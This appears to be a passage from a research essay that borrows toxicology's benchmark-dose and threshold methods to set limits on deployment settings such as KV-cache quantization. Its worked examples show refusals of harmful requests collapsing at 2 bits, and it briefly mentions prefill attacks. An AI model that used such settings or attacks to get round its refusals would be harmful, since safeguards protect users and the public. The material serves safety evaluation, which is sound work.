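Loose acceptance also saves less computation than the number of accepted tokens suggests, because it can make replies longer. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested five acceptance rules in 360 combinations of models, tasks and rules. At the loosest settings, the software accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per round on average, but replies became 1.54 times as long. In 114 combinations, the main model needed more passes than with exact speculation. The study kept the depth fixed at 6 and did not measure safety.

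The rate of harm also depends on the draft model, and giving more influence to a draft model trained for safety can lower it. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, used a small model with extra safety training to influence a larger one. Their software tracks how often the two models agree and gives the small model more influence when agreement is low, since low agreement often indicates a harmful request. This made the larger model more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of a harmful reply.

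## How does model averaging help when the shape of the curve is unknown?

A benchmark dose usually lies between two tested doses, so it depends on the curve that joins them. Most experiments on deployment settings have tested only a handful of doses, too few to show the curve's shape. Model averaging fits several curves and combines their benchmark doses, giving more weight to the curves that fit better.

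The older practice is to fit several curves, keep the best one and calculate its interval as if that choice were certain. But a repeat of the same experiment might have favoured a different curve with a different benchmark dose. The interval leaves out this variation, so it is too narrow, and the lower bound (BMDL) tends to be too high. Hardy and colleagues add that the second- or third-best curve may be closer to the truth than the best one. They see the aim as finding every plausible value of the benchmark dose rather than a single best estimate.

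### Weighting and mixing the curves

In the Bayesian version, each curve j starts with a prior probability, p_j. EFSA's default gives every curve the same one. The weight of the curve after the experiment is

w_j = p_j · M_j / Σ p_i · M_i

where the sum covers all the curves. M_j is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed counts under curve j, averaged over all the parameter values that the prior allows. A flexible curve spreads its predictions over many possible results, so it earns a high marginal likelihood only if the extra flexibility improves the fit enough.

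Marginal likelihoods are hard to calculate exactly. A common shortcut uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC_j = −2·ln L_j + q_j·ln n

M_j ≈ exp(−BIC_j / 2)

Here L_j is the curve's highest likelihood, q_j is its number of parameters and n is the number of observations. If two curves have equal priors and their BICs differ by 2, the curve with the lower BIC gets 2.7 times as much weight. If they differ by 10, it gets about 150 times as much.

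Each curve also has its own distribution of plausible benchmark doses. To mix them, the software

1. picks a curve at random, according to the weights,
2. draws a benchmark dose from that curve's distribution, and
3. repeats this thousands of times.

The 5th and 95th percentiles of the draws are the BMDL and BMDU. If two equally weighted curves give benchmark doses near 10 and near 40, the mixed distribution has two humps, and its interval covers both. A plain average of the two estimates would be about 25, which neither curve supports.

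### EFSA's change of method and the Dutch objections

EFSA recommended model averaging in 2017, using a non-Bayesian (frequentist) form with a bootstrap. The software simulated many new datasets from the fitted curves, refitted the curves to each one and took percentiles of the resulting benchmark doses. In 2022, More and colleagues replaced this with the Bayesian version, partly because it can use results from earlier studies. COT attributes EPA's reluctance to follow to concerns about complexity and interpretability.

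RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, objected to EFSA's new guidance and in 2023 started a formal procedure for scientific disagreements. The two sides met that December and agreed on the minutes in June 2024 (EFSA, 2023). RIVM objected mainly to the curves and assumptions that EFSA had built into its Bayesian methods, not to Bayesian methods as such.

One objection was that the new software sometimes gave very different BMDLs from the old. RIVM also wanted the parameters to have the same biological meaning in every curve, and showed that in some curves they did not. In one example, switching a measurement from centimetres to millimetres changed the benchmark dose estimated with one of 16 curves by a factor of up to 50. EFSA replied that a more varied set of curves is more likely to include one close to the truth, and that averaging gives little weight to curves that fit badly. In RIVM's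 example, the averaged result was the same in both units.

RIVM and EFSA also disagreed about whether to use a NOAEL when the data are poor. RIVM argued that data too weak for a benchmark dose are also too weak for a NOAEL, and that using one only hides the uncertainty. EFSA said it would use a NOAEL only in extreme cases, such as a study with no response at any dose, and would report the benchmark-dose interval alongside it. RIVM's argument is stronger, since small studies tend to produce high NOAELs.

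Much of the dispute concerns continuous outcomes and does not affect refusal, which is a yes-or-no outcome, but the disagreement about steepness does affect it. EFSA considers values of the shape parameter k below 1 implausible because they make a curve infinitely steep at zero dose. It uses a prior that makes these values unlikely without excluding them. RIVM thinks EFSA's view comes from measuring the distance between doses by subtraction. RIVM prefers ratios, so that going from 1 mg to 2 mg is the same step as going from 10 mg to 20 mg.

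This choice could change the limit for a deployment setting. For Gemini 3 Flash in long contexts, raising k from the fitted 0.43 to 1 made the benchmark dose nearly eight times as high. EFSA's prior would raise the estimate, making the limit more lenient, because of a belief about how chemicals act in bodies that nobody has shown to hold for language models.

The meeting ended without agreement, and the argument has continued in print. *The use of canonical dose-response models for benchmark dose analysis* (2025) proposed a framework for continuous data based on principles of risk assessment. In *Letter to the Editor*, Cortiñas Abrahantes, Solazzo and colleagues (2025) criticized it, citing an analysis of 3,755 sets of organ weights as evidence against relying on a single type of distribution.

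### How much better are the Bayesian intervals?

Aerts, Kremer and colleagues (2026), in *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination*, compared EFSA's software with PROAST, the frequentist program that RIVM uses. For one comparison, they started from a study of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, in which the measured response fell by about 10% between the control group and the highest dose. They simulated 1,000 similar datasets, discarded 353 that showed no clear effect, and used each of the remaining 647 to estimate the dose that changes the response by 5%.

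| | EFSA's Bayesian software | PROAST |
|---|---|---|
| BMDU less than 50 times the BMDL | 83% | 3% |
| Median ratio of BMDU to BMDL | 10 | 267 |
| Intervals that contain the true benchmark dose (target 90%) | 87% | 94% |

PROAST's intervals contained the true value slightly more often, but most were too wide to be useful.

The gap between 83% and 3% probably comes mostly from one default setting in PROAST, so it is weaker evidence about Bayesian statistics than it seems. That setting requires the largest possible effect to change the response by a factor of at least 1.3, which here means a fall of at least 23%. Aerts and colleagues simulated their data from one of the curves fitted by EFSA's software, which levelled off after a fall of about 9%, so PROAST could not fit the true curve. When Aerts and colleagues removed the constraint and reanalysed the original data, PROAST's interval ran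 from 2.45 to 37.3, a ratio of 15, while the Bayesian interval ran from 6.33 to 148, a ratio of 23. Two of the four authors also work for EFSA.

Their example with yes-or-no data is closer to a refusal test. It had only eight litters of rats at each of four doses. The Bayesian interval was 0.18 to 1.43 mg/kg, while PROAST's was 0.00002 to 0.62. So few litters allow only a small number of distinct simulated datasets, and PROAST's lower bound varied between almost zero and more than 0.25 depending on how many datasets the program simulated. A test with hundreds of prompts is much less likely to have this problem.

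Neither program did well when the true k was 0.4. The intervals missed the true benchmark dose in 23% of simulations with EFSA's software and 28% with PROAST. Averaging therefore does not remove the difficulty with curves that start very steeply.

### A benchmark dose for Llama-3.1

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* gives enough detail for a worked example, although it does not fit any dose-response curves. At 16 bits, Llama-3.1-8B refused 484 of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. The table shows how many of those refusals turned into compliance when the researchers rounded the KV cache to b bits, which we treat as a dose of d = 1/(2^b − 1).

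| Bits | Dose d | Refusals that flipped, of 484 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.067 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 8 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 281 | 58.1% |

The four results appear to use the same rounding scheme, with a separate grid for each token. A second table in the paper repeats the 4-bit and 2-bit results with that description, but a passage about a larger model describes the grids differently.

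The simplest calculation uses only the 3-bit and 2-bit results. The model had refused all 484 requests at 16 bits, so the background flip rate is zero. For a Weibull curve, −ln(1 − P) equals b·d^k, where b is now the curve's rate parameter and not a number of bits. That quantity is 0.0167 at 3 bits and 0.869 at 2 bits. It grows 52-fold while the dose grows 2.33-fold, so

k = ln 52 / ln 2.33 = 4.7

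BMD = 0.333 × (0.105 / 0.869)^(1/4.7) = 0.212

where 0.105 is −ln(0.9), for an extra risk of 10%. A dose converts back to bits as log2(1 + 1/d), which gives 2.5 bits. The log-logistic curve gives a dose of 0.205, or 2.6 bits.

A quantal-linear curve through the 2-bit result puts the benchmark dose at 0.040, or 4.7 bits. But it also predicts that 31% of refusals, or 150, flip at 3 bits. Only 8 did, so the linear curve is clearly wrong. Two points cannot test the Weibull or log-logistic curve, because each has two free parameters and can fit any two rising points exactly.

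The Weibull curve predicts only 0.2 flips at 4 bits and practically none at 8, but the observed counts were 4 and 1. The extra flips look like churn. Fitting the curve to them would distort it so much that it would predict about 18 flips at 3 bits. It is better to add a third parameter, a constant floor of flips that any rounding causes, and to measure extra risk relative to that floor.

Four of EFSA's eight curves fit well with the floor: the Weibull, the log-logistic, the log-normal (which uses the cumulative normal distribution of ln d) and the inverse exponential, exp(−b·d^−k). They have the same number of parameters, so the BIC penalty cancels and the weights depend only on the likelihoods.

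| Curve | Benchmark dose for 10% extra risk (bits) | Approximate 90% interval (bits) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 2.47 | 2.34–2.58 | 26% |
| Log-logistic | 2.51 | 2.38–2.61 | 25% |
| Log-normal | 2.58 | 2.47–2.66 | 24% |
| Inverse exponential | 2.67 | 2.57–2.74 | 24% |
| Two-stage | Does not fit | | 0% |
| Quantal-linear | Does not fit | | 0% |
| Weighted mixture | 2.55 | 2.38–2.70 | |

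The two-stage curve, another of EFSA's eight, can rise no faster than the square of the dose, so it predicts about 56 flips at 3 bits. Adding EFSA's remaining three curves would make the mixture more complete but would probably not change it much.

The first and fourth rows show why choosing a single curve is risky. The Weibull and inverse exponential curves fit almost equally well, but their intervals barely overlap. A tester who kept only the Weibull curve would report a lower bound of 2.58 bits and would not know that another curve, which fits about as well, gives a best estimate of 2.67 bits. The mixture covers most of both intervals.

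EFSA's software would give slightly different numbers because its default prior limits steepness to at most 5, and the fitted steepness is 5.0 for the Weibull curve and 5.6 for the log-logistic.

### From 2.5 bits to a real format

Nobody ships a 2.5-bit cache with evenly spaced levels, so an operator must round up to a real format. The more cautious end of the interval is 2.7 bits, which rounds up to 3. At a benchmark response of 1%, which is easier to defend for requests about weapons, the benchmark dose is almost exactly 3 bits under all four curves. The lower bound on that dose is about 3.2 bits, which rounds up to 4. The choice of benchmark response therefore matters more here than the choice among the four curves.

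In dose units, the upper end of the interval from 2.38 to 2.70 bits is only 1.3 times its lower end, far below EFSA's cut-off of 50. Most of that narrowness comes from assuming a smooth curve between 3 bits and 2, where there are no measurements. The data would look the same if refusal collapsed suddenly at 2.9 bits. The ladder also lacks the intermediate level of response that More and colleagues expect, since it goes straight from 1.7% to 58.1%.

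The binomial intervals also account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and AdvBench's requests are unusually blatant. On HarmBench, the same model flipped 5.3% of its refusals at 4 bits and 12.0% at 3 bits, so it reaches a 10% flip rate between those two formats. An operator would accept 3 bits based on AdvBench but require 4 based on HarmBench.

Flip rates also overstate the net harm. At 3 bits, Llama complied with 8 AdvBench requests it had originally refused, but it refused 25 it had originally fulfilled, so total refusals rose from 484 to 501. At 2 bits, total refusals fell to 211.

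| Bits | Extra risk based on flips | Extra risk based on the net change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | −1.4% |
| 3 | 1.7% | −3.5% |
| 2 | 58.1% | 56.4% |

By the net measure, 3 bits makes the model safer on this list, and the benchmark dose is somewhere between 3 and 2 bits, though there is even less evidence about where. The 3-bit setting is still not a good choice, because its extra risk of false refusals is about 25%, well above a benchmark response of 10%.

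### What averaging cannot do

Averaging can only combine the shapes on the list. EFSA's eight curves all rise with dose, so any weighted average of them does too. None of them could fit the dip at 4 and 3 bits in the last table's net changes, so the dip would be counted as chance variation around a flat background. The software would still produce weights, because they always add up to 100%, even if every curve is wrong. EFSA's software therefore also compares the best curve with a model that fits each dose group separately, and warns the user if the curve fits much worse.

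The weights also say little about low doses. Nearly all the evidence for or against a curve comes from doses where many replies change. In the Llama example, the four surviving curves have almost the same weight but make wildly different predictions about the extra risk at 4 bits:

| Curve | Predicted extra risk at 4 bits |
|---|---|
| Weibull | 1 in 3,900 |
| Log-logistic | 1 in 6,000 |
| Log-normal | 1 in 300,000 |
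| Inverse exponential | 1 in 7 trillion |

The weighted average is about 1 in 9,000, and it depends almost entirely on which curves are on the list and on their equal priors. Adding another curve like the inverse exponential would lower the average without any new evidence. The churn at 4 bits, about 1 flip in 200, would hide all these risks in a test of this size.

The result also does not carry over to other systems. KIVI, a rounding method that gives each key channel its own grid, lowered Llama's flip rate at 2 bits from 58.1% to 17.6%. If the curve's steepness stayed the same, the benchmark dose would move to about 2.1 bits. For a different model, the error could be much larger and could make an unsafe setting look safe. Qwen-2.5-7B had already lost most of its refusals at 4 bits, and nobody could have predicted that from an interval calculated from Llama's replies.

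### Priors from earlier models

A Bayesian analysis can use information from earlier studies. Aerts and colleagues tried this with five studies of lung weight in mice that had inhaled chemicals thought to act in the same way. They analysed the first four separately, mixed the resulting distributions of the benchmark dose and used the mixture as the prior for the fifth. This reduced the fifth study's ratio of BMDU to BMDL from 69 to 13, which is within EFSA's cut-off.

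The chemicals differed in potency, so Aerts and colleagues first divided each study's doses by the dose that caused a fixed, larger effect in that study. As a result, the prior mainly described the shape of the curve. They rescaled the fifth study's doses using that study's own data, so the interval for that study may be somewhat too narrow.

The ten other models in *Alignment Collapse* could supply a prior for a new model in the same way. The table groups them by where their flip rate on AdvBench first passes 10%.

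| Passes 10% between | Models |
|---|---|
| 8 and 4 bits | Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B |
| 4 and 3 bits | DeepSeek-7B, Phi-3.5-mini, Yi-1.5-9B |
| 3 and 2 bits | Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Small-24B, Yi-1.5-34B, Qwen-2.5-72B |

A prior for the benchmark dose based on these models would be very wide. Knowing a new model's developer would not narrow it much, since the Qwen and Yi families each appear in two rows. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B pass 10% almost entirely through churn, so a prior based on flips would also make new models look more fragile than they are. A cautious limit would depend on the most sensitive few per cent of models, and a sample of ten provides almost no information about those.

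Information about shape may transfer better. For the seven models in the last two rows, the two-point Weibull calculation gives a steepness between 1.8 and 6.9. These values vary a lot, but all are well above 1, so a prior built from them would give a linear curve less weight before anyone had tested the new model.

More and colleagues say that analysts should decide whether to use such a prior before they see how it changes the result. They should also check that the earlier experiments resemble the new one. If the prior conflicts with the new data, the interval can be wider than it would be without the prior. Aerts and colleagues say that how to judge this resemblance is an open question even for mice, which change much more slowly than language models.

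A prior is most valuable when new data are hard to collect, as in a two-year animal study. *Alignment Collapse* reports that testing every bit-width and labeling the replies took about ten hours per model. When testing is this quick, it makes more sense to test the new model directly and use earlier models mainly to decide which bit-widths to include.

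## Is there a safe level, or does every step add some risk?

Four curves fitted Llama-3.1-8B's lost refusals about equally well, but their estimates of the extra risk at 4 bits ranged from 1 in 3,900 to 1 in 7 trillion. Toxicologists have the same problem with any dose too low to test. They can't tell from the data which curve is right, so they argue from how the harm occurs, and they hold three main positions.

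Suppose a chemical harms an extra 10% of subjects at some dose. At a tenth of that dose, the linear no-threshold (LNT) model predicts harm to about an extra 1%. If there is a threshold, the smaller dose may harm nobody. Supporters of hormesis think a small dose could even do some good.

### Repair, proportional damage or protection

The case for thresholds starts with the fact that cells repair much of their damage and a tissue can lose some cells and still work. The clearest examples are injuries that occur only when many cells die, such as radiation burns. In its July 2026 proposal on radiation rules, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that research has found doses below which such injuries do not occur, so a regulator can set a limit some way below those doses. Even these thresholds can turn out to be too high. There is growing evidence that cataracts form at lower doses than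 experts thought, and they may have no threshold.

Cancer may work differently, because one damaged cell can start a tumour. If each unit of radiation has the same small chance of causing that damage, risk is proportional to dose down to zero. A 2012 staff paper that NRC quotes says a threshold would require DNA repair to work perfectly at low doses, or a single particle track to be harmless. The body's later defences against tumours are efficient, but they "can be bypassed".

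The best evidence for LNT comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, whose risk of solid cancers rises in proportion to dose from about 10 rem upwards (the rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted by biological effect). Below 10 rem, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect, so LNT assumes that the same line continues. Critics point out that cells respond to low doses with repair and other adaptations, which a straight line leaves out. But a 2020 review that NRC cites concluded that a threshold for cancer, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem, which is a fifth of what a US worker may legally receive in a year.

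Supporters of hormesis say the adaptations more than make up for the damage. In 2015, NRC received three petitions, based largely on this idea, to loosen its rules. One proposed change was to raise the public limit to 10 rem a year, a hundred times the present limit. NRC refused in 2021, citing a lack of "compelling evidence" and of support from any authoritative scientific body. Cells do adapt, but that doesn't show that the whole person ends up healthier.

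A language model can tolerate some disturbances, although it has no equivalent of DNA repair. At temperature zero, its text stays the same as long as the disturbance doesn't change which token is most likely at each step. Some results also resemble hormesis, in which a small dose of something harmful is beneficial. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused more harmful prompts with a 3-bit KV cache, but it also refused far more harmless ones, so it had not become better at telling the two apart.

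### How sharp thresholds produce a smooth curve

A population can show a smooth curve even if every member has a sharp threshold. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A subject comes to harm only when the dose exceeds that subject's own threshold.
2. Thresholds differ between subjects.
3. Therefore, the share of subjects harmed at dose d is the share with thresholds below d, which rises gradually with d.

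Toxicologists call the spread of thresholds across subjects a tolerance distribution. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 mg, a dose of 10 mg harms 10% of subjects and a dose of 1 mg harms 1%. The share of subjects harmed therefore follows the LNT line, even though no subject is harmed by a dose below their own threshold.

So a smooth curve is no evidence against individual thresholds. But the argument doesn't prove that a population has no safe dose, which would require some subjects to have thresholds arbitrarily close to zero. If the thresholds ranged from 20 to 100 mg, 20 mg would be safe for everyone.

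### When a dose adds to harm that already happens

In 1976, Crump, Hoel, Langley and Peto gave a reason to expect a straight line at low doses even if the full curve bends sharply. Their argument also starts from simple premises:

1. Some subjects suffer the harm without any dose, because of a background process.
2. The dose adds to that same process, so a subject who receives dose d has a total exposure of b + d, where b is the background exposure.
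3. Risk rises smoothly with total exposure and is already rising at b.
4. Therefore, a small dose raises risk in proportion to its size.

If H is the risk at a given total exposure, and H′(b) is the slope of its curve at b, then

H(b + d) − H(b) ≈ H′(b) × d

because a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. The table shows the extra risk for a Weibull curve with k = 3 and a background of 5%. In the last column, the dose follows the same curve but acts through a separate process.

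| Added dose, as a share of b | Adds to the background process | Acts separately |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 0.000005% |

Cutting the dose tenfold, from 10% to 1%, reduces the risk about elevenfold in the middle column and a thousandfold in the last column.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. A dose that acts through its own process can have a threshold even if the harm is common for other reasons. The argument also doesn't give the size of the slope, which may be tiny. A straight line from the top row to zero would predict an extra risk of 3.0% at a tenth of the background exposure, nearly twice the true figure. "Linear near zero" is therefore a weaker claim than "linear from the lowest dose tested".

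### Prompts near the line between refusal and compliance

Both arguments apply well to prompts. If each prompt has a refusal margin, as in the simple account of rounding damage, the language model complies when that margin is negative. Each prompt then has a sharp threshold, because a disturbance changes the decision only if it exceeds the margin. Prompts whose margins are negative before any disturbance make up the background harm, and a disturbance that lowers margins adds to the process that produces it.

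The effect of a low dose depends on whether the disturbance has a consistent direction. A consistent push towards compliance flips every refusal whose margin is smaller than the push, so the effect of a small push is proportional to its size. Random noise flips some refusals to compliance and some compliant responses to refusal, and these changes nearly cancel. Compliance still rises slightly, but only because more prompts lie just on the refusing side of the boundary than just on the complying side.

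The table shows the change in the rate of harmful replies, in percentage points, for invented margins that follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The background rate is 2.3%.

| Size of the disturbance | Consistent push towards compliance | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13.6 | +5.6 |
| 0.1 | +0.60 | +0.054 |
| 0.01 | +0.054 | +0.0005 |

Making the push ten times smaller reduces its effect to roughly a tenth, while making the noise ten times smaller reduces its effect to about a hundredth. Individual decisions are less stable than one would expect from the noise column. Noise of 0.1 would change about 0.4% of all labels, and that share shrinks only in proportion to the noise.

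This model fits Kaya's experiments with scaled rounding errors, in which the rate of harmful replies changed almost linearly with the real error but barely changed on average with random errors of the same size. The toxicological argument doesn't fully carry over, though. A chemical that adds to a harmful process can only increase harm, but a consistent change to a language model can increase or reduce it, and in Kaya's Llama model it reduced harmful compliance. Additivity therefore implies a straight line, but not necessarily one that slopes upwards. The smallest error Kaya tested was half of the 4-bit error, and nobody has checked whether the relationship stays linear below that.

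Temperature is a form of random noise. For any single firm refusal, the chance of compliance is practically flat near zero. But if the gaps between refusal and compliance are spread evenly near zero, the average share of refusals lost in a single reply is proportional to

∫ 1 / (1 + exp(g/T)) dg = T × ln 2

where the integral runs over all positive gaps g. A collection of flat-starting curves can therefore add up to a straight line, which would explain why Larsen found so many unstable decisions at a temperature of only 0.3.

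The sudden collapse in refusals when the KV cache is quantized looks more like a threshold. Gemma-2-9B lost fewer than 1% of its refusals at 3 bits and over 90% at 2 bits. But a smooth curve can look just as sudden if most margins are wide. Llama-3.1-8B had 4 flips out of 484 at 4 bits and 8 at 3 bits, where the relative rounding step is twice as large. This doubling is consistent with churn from random noise, although counts this small fit many other patterns.

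The Llama results contradict a straight line drawn down from the benchmark dose. EPA normally draws such a line, from the point of departure to zero, for a chemical that damages DNA. If the line starts at the cautious end of the Llama interval, 10% extra risk at 2.7 bits, it predicts about 18 flips at 4 bits. Only 4 occurred, and some of those were probably churn, so the line overstates the risk at 4 bits at least fourfold.

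At temperature zero, any fixed list of prompts has a true threshold, because a disturbance smaller than the smallest refusal margin changes none of the refusals. But this threshold depends mostly on the length of the list. With the margins assumed above, the smallest would typically be about 0.04 among 520 prompts and about 0.00002 among a million. People who search for borderline wordings would find even smaller margins.

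### A cliff in steering experiments

The sharpest failure so far comes from Bhandari and Wade, who altered the internal activity of four models to make their reasoning longer or shorter. They counted a reply as a failure if it got stuck repeating itself or did not end within 2,048 tokens. They had also planned to study refusal but dropped it, so their results are evidence about the shape of a curve and not about safety.

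Pushing towards longer text worked gradually at first. Qwen2.5-7B's median reply grew from 203 to 258 tokens as the push rose from 0 to 40. Beyond that, replies grew towards the length limit until none ended before reaching it. Pushing towards shorter text shortened replies only slightly before the models abruptly produced nothing.

| Model | Range of pushes with few failures | Smaller end of the range, relative to the model's own activity | Most shortening before collapse |
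|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40 to +40 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | −4 to +4 | 0.38 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −200 to +200 | 0.50 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 to +8 | 0.64 | 30% |

The third column divides the push by the average size of the model's activity at the layer where the push was applied. This reduces a fiftyfold difference between models to about fourfold, so much of the apparent difference in sensitivity comes from the choice of dose scale. Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits barely moved the cliff.

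These cliffs don't prove that smaller pushes are harmless. Bhandari and Wade used about ten prompts per push in each of five repeats, and their usable range included pushes with failure rates up to 10%. Even with no failures in 50 replies, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%. A test of this size can't distinguish a true threshold from a very steep curve.

The cliff also broke their method for finding the push that causes a preset effect. The method used the most extreme result as its reference point, which for three of the four models was the collapse to empty replies. The curve always crossed half the maximum effect between the last push that worked and the first at which every reply failed, so the exact crossing point came from interpolating across a gap with no data. Leaving out pushes at which more than 10% of replies failed largely fixed the problem.

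### What zero failures can show

If a model refuses all n harmful prompts in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This one-sided bound is slightly lower than the two-sided ones in EPA's examples.

| Prompts with no failures | Failures per million that the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 520 | 5,800 |
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 |

A perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts is therefore compatible with about 5,800 failures per million harmful requests. This estimate holds only if those requests resemble the ones on the list. The judge's errors also limit what longer tests can measure. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand would report about 3,000 failures in 3 million safe replies.

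Small effects are even harder to find when the harm also occurs without the exposure. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) reports the NRC's estimate that 0.1 rem a year raises the lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would have to follow two groups of about 206,000 people each for life, and the groups would have to match in smoking, diet and everything else that affects cancer.

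In E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), the nuclear engineer Steven Biegalski says there is "really no evidence" of harm at the legal limits. At the public limit of 0.1 rem, we would expect to find no evidence even if LNT is correct. That expectation is weaker at the workers' limit of 5 rem a year. A worker at that limit would reach 10 rem in two years, and the bomb survivors' cancer rates visibly rise at that dose, though the survivors received their doses all at once.

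Testers of language models can run the same prompts at every setting, which makes small increases in risk much easier to detect, but very small increases still take too many prompts. If a change of setting alters 1% of labels, detecting an increase of 100 harmful replies per million takes nearly 8 million prompts. For smaller increases, the choice between a threshold and a straight line depends on assumptions about margins and mechanisms. Regulators face the same choice for radiation and chemicals, and two US agencies have recently reopened the question.

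### Radiation: keeping the model but dropping the rule

US nuclear rules combine dose limits with ALARA, which requires operators to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable even below those limits. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The order said that they "lack sound scientific basis", according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026). On 1 July 2026, the NRC announced that it would keep LNT and the dose limits but remove ALARA (NRC, 2026). It found no agreed alternative to LNT that was ready for use, and not enough evidence to set a threshold for cancer.

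The proposal would replace ALARA with duties that begin at set doses. Workers would need training if they might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem. Operators would not have to reduce public doses below 0.025 rem. Above that level, they could use a cost-benefit analysis to show that a further reduction is not worthwhile. Zhang reports that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem (one rem avoided for one person) as an example of a reasonable cost.

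The NRC complains that ALARA has no clear stopping point, so operators and inspectors have come to treat it as "as low as possible". Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, agrees and told Pappas that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives an example in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026). Workers may wear respirators and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose, and the resulting heat stress may hurt them more than the radiation would.

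The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) argues that if no dose is safe, there is no basis for dropping the duty to reduce doses. But LNT implies only that some risk remains, and doesn't determine how much to spend on removing it. NRC's example price of $5,200 per person-rem itself depends on LNT, because if there were a threshold above these doses, the spending would prevent no deaths. Under LNT, a person who receives 0.1 rem a year for 70 years receives 7 rem in total, which raises their risk of dying of cancer by 0.35 percentage points, or about 0.05 points per rem. At that rate, $5,200 per person-rem is about $10 million per death avoided.

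A better objection is that the limits were always meant to be used alongside ALARA. Higley points out that the average worker's dose has stayed far below 5 rem under ALARA, while the international recommendation is an average of 2 rem a year. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist, told Pappas that, under the linear model, receiving 5 rem every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime cancer risk. The US workplace safety agency already considers a risk of one death per 1,000 workers significant.

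The NRC expects actual doses to stay low because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Amir Bahadori, who directs a nuclear engineering program, is less sure that they will stay low without pressure from the regulator. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that the proposal would loosen the standard for radioactive releases from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. According to ASNT (2026), an NRC staff member replied to similar criticism that 0.025 rem is only the level at which operators must report releases, and that they must still monitor them "down to zero".

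The financial benefit looks small. The NRC estimates that the industry would save $9.53 million a year, while a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. The comment period ended on 31 August 2026. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

### Formaldehyde: replacing the line with a threshold

The US government is moving away from the linear model for formaldehyde, a gas used in wood products, plastics and glues. In a December 2025 draft, EPA (2025) bases its limit on irritation of the eyes and airways and says that preventing irritation will also prevent cancer. According to AIHA's *EPA Proposes Threshold for Formaldehyde Risk* (2025), the earlier evaluation started from 0.5 parts per million (ppm) for short exposures and divided by an uncertainty factor of 10, which gives 0.05 ppm. The draft starts from 0.3 ppm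 and divides by 1. That is a sixfold increase, although ProPublica reports that the amount EPA considers safe to inhale has nearly doubled.

Supporters of the threshold argue that formaldehyde causes tumours only where it enters the body, and only at concentrations high enough to injure cells. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, says the revision reflects the advice of EPA's scientific advisers. According to a legal commentary in the National Law Review, 0.3 ppm is also closer to the values used in other countries.

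The main scientific objection is that formaldehyde damages DNA directly. EPA's guidelines call for a linear model for such chemicals. UCSF PRHE's *Comments from Scientists, Academics, and Clinicians* (2026) cites more than 100 pages of evidence from EPA's 2024 assessment, including DNA damage in exposed animals and people, while the draft covers cancer from inhalation in just over a page. The signatories also object to removing the uncertainty factor, which allowed for people more sensitive than average.

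The human body naturally produces some formaldehyde. If inhaled formaldehyde damages DNA in the same way as the body's own, it adds to an existing process, and by the additivity argument its effect at low doses should be linear, though possibly very small. If tumours start only after the gas has injured enough cells, a threshold is plausible. Evidence of direct DNA damage is therefore a strong reason to doubt a zero-risk threshold, but it doesn't show that the earlier estimate of the slope was right.

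EPA's draft also assumes that irritation always appears at lower doses than cancer, however long the exposure lasts. Operators make a similar assumption when they rely on a drop in text quality as a warning that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests. That assumption was wrong for Yi-1.5-9B with a 3-bit KV cache.

Critics also distrust the process. ProPublica reports that two senior officials in the EPA office responsible for the draft used to work for the American Chemistry Council. EPA responds that its ethics advisers approved their involvement and that the draft corrects flawed analyses. EPA also says it followed recommendations from the National Academies of Sciences, among others, while ProPublica says the Academies had reviewed and supported EPA's earlier decision to reject a threshold.

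The practical effect is limited so far. The draft withdraws the finding of unreasonable risk for 5 of 58 uses, and EPA still considers formaldehyde an unreasonable risk overall. The comment period closed on 2 February 2026. In September 2026, EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* page still listed the draft as the latest step.

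## How could a limit on a deployment setting be set and enforced?

Toxicologists divide a benchmark dose by uncertainty factors before they use it as a limit, because a study of a few hundred rats cannot show how people will react, how much people differ, or what lifetime exposure will do. Applying such factors to a deployment setting is a proposal, not established practice, but the KV-cache data on Llama-3.1 are good enough to try it.

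### The reference dose

Dividing the point of departure by all the uncertainty factors gives the reference dose:

reference dose = point of departure / (factor 1 × factor 2 × …)

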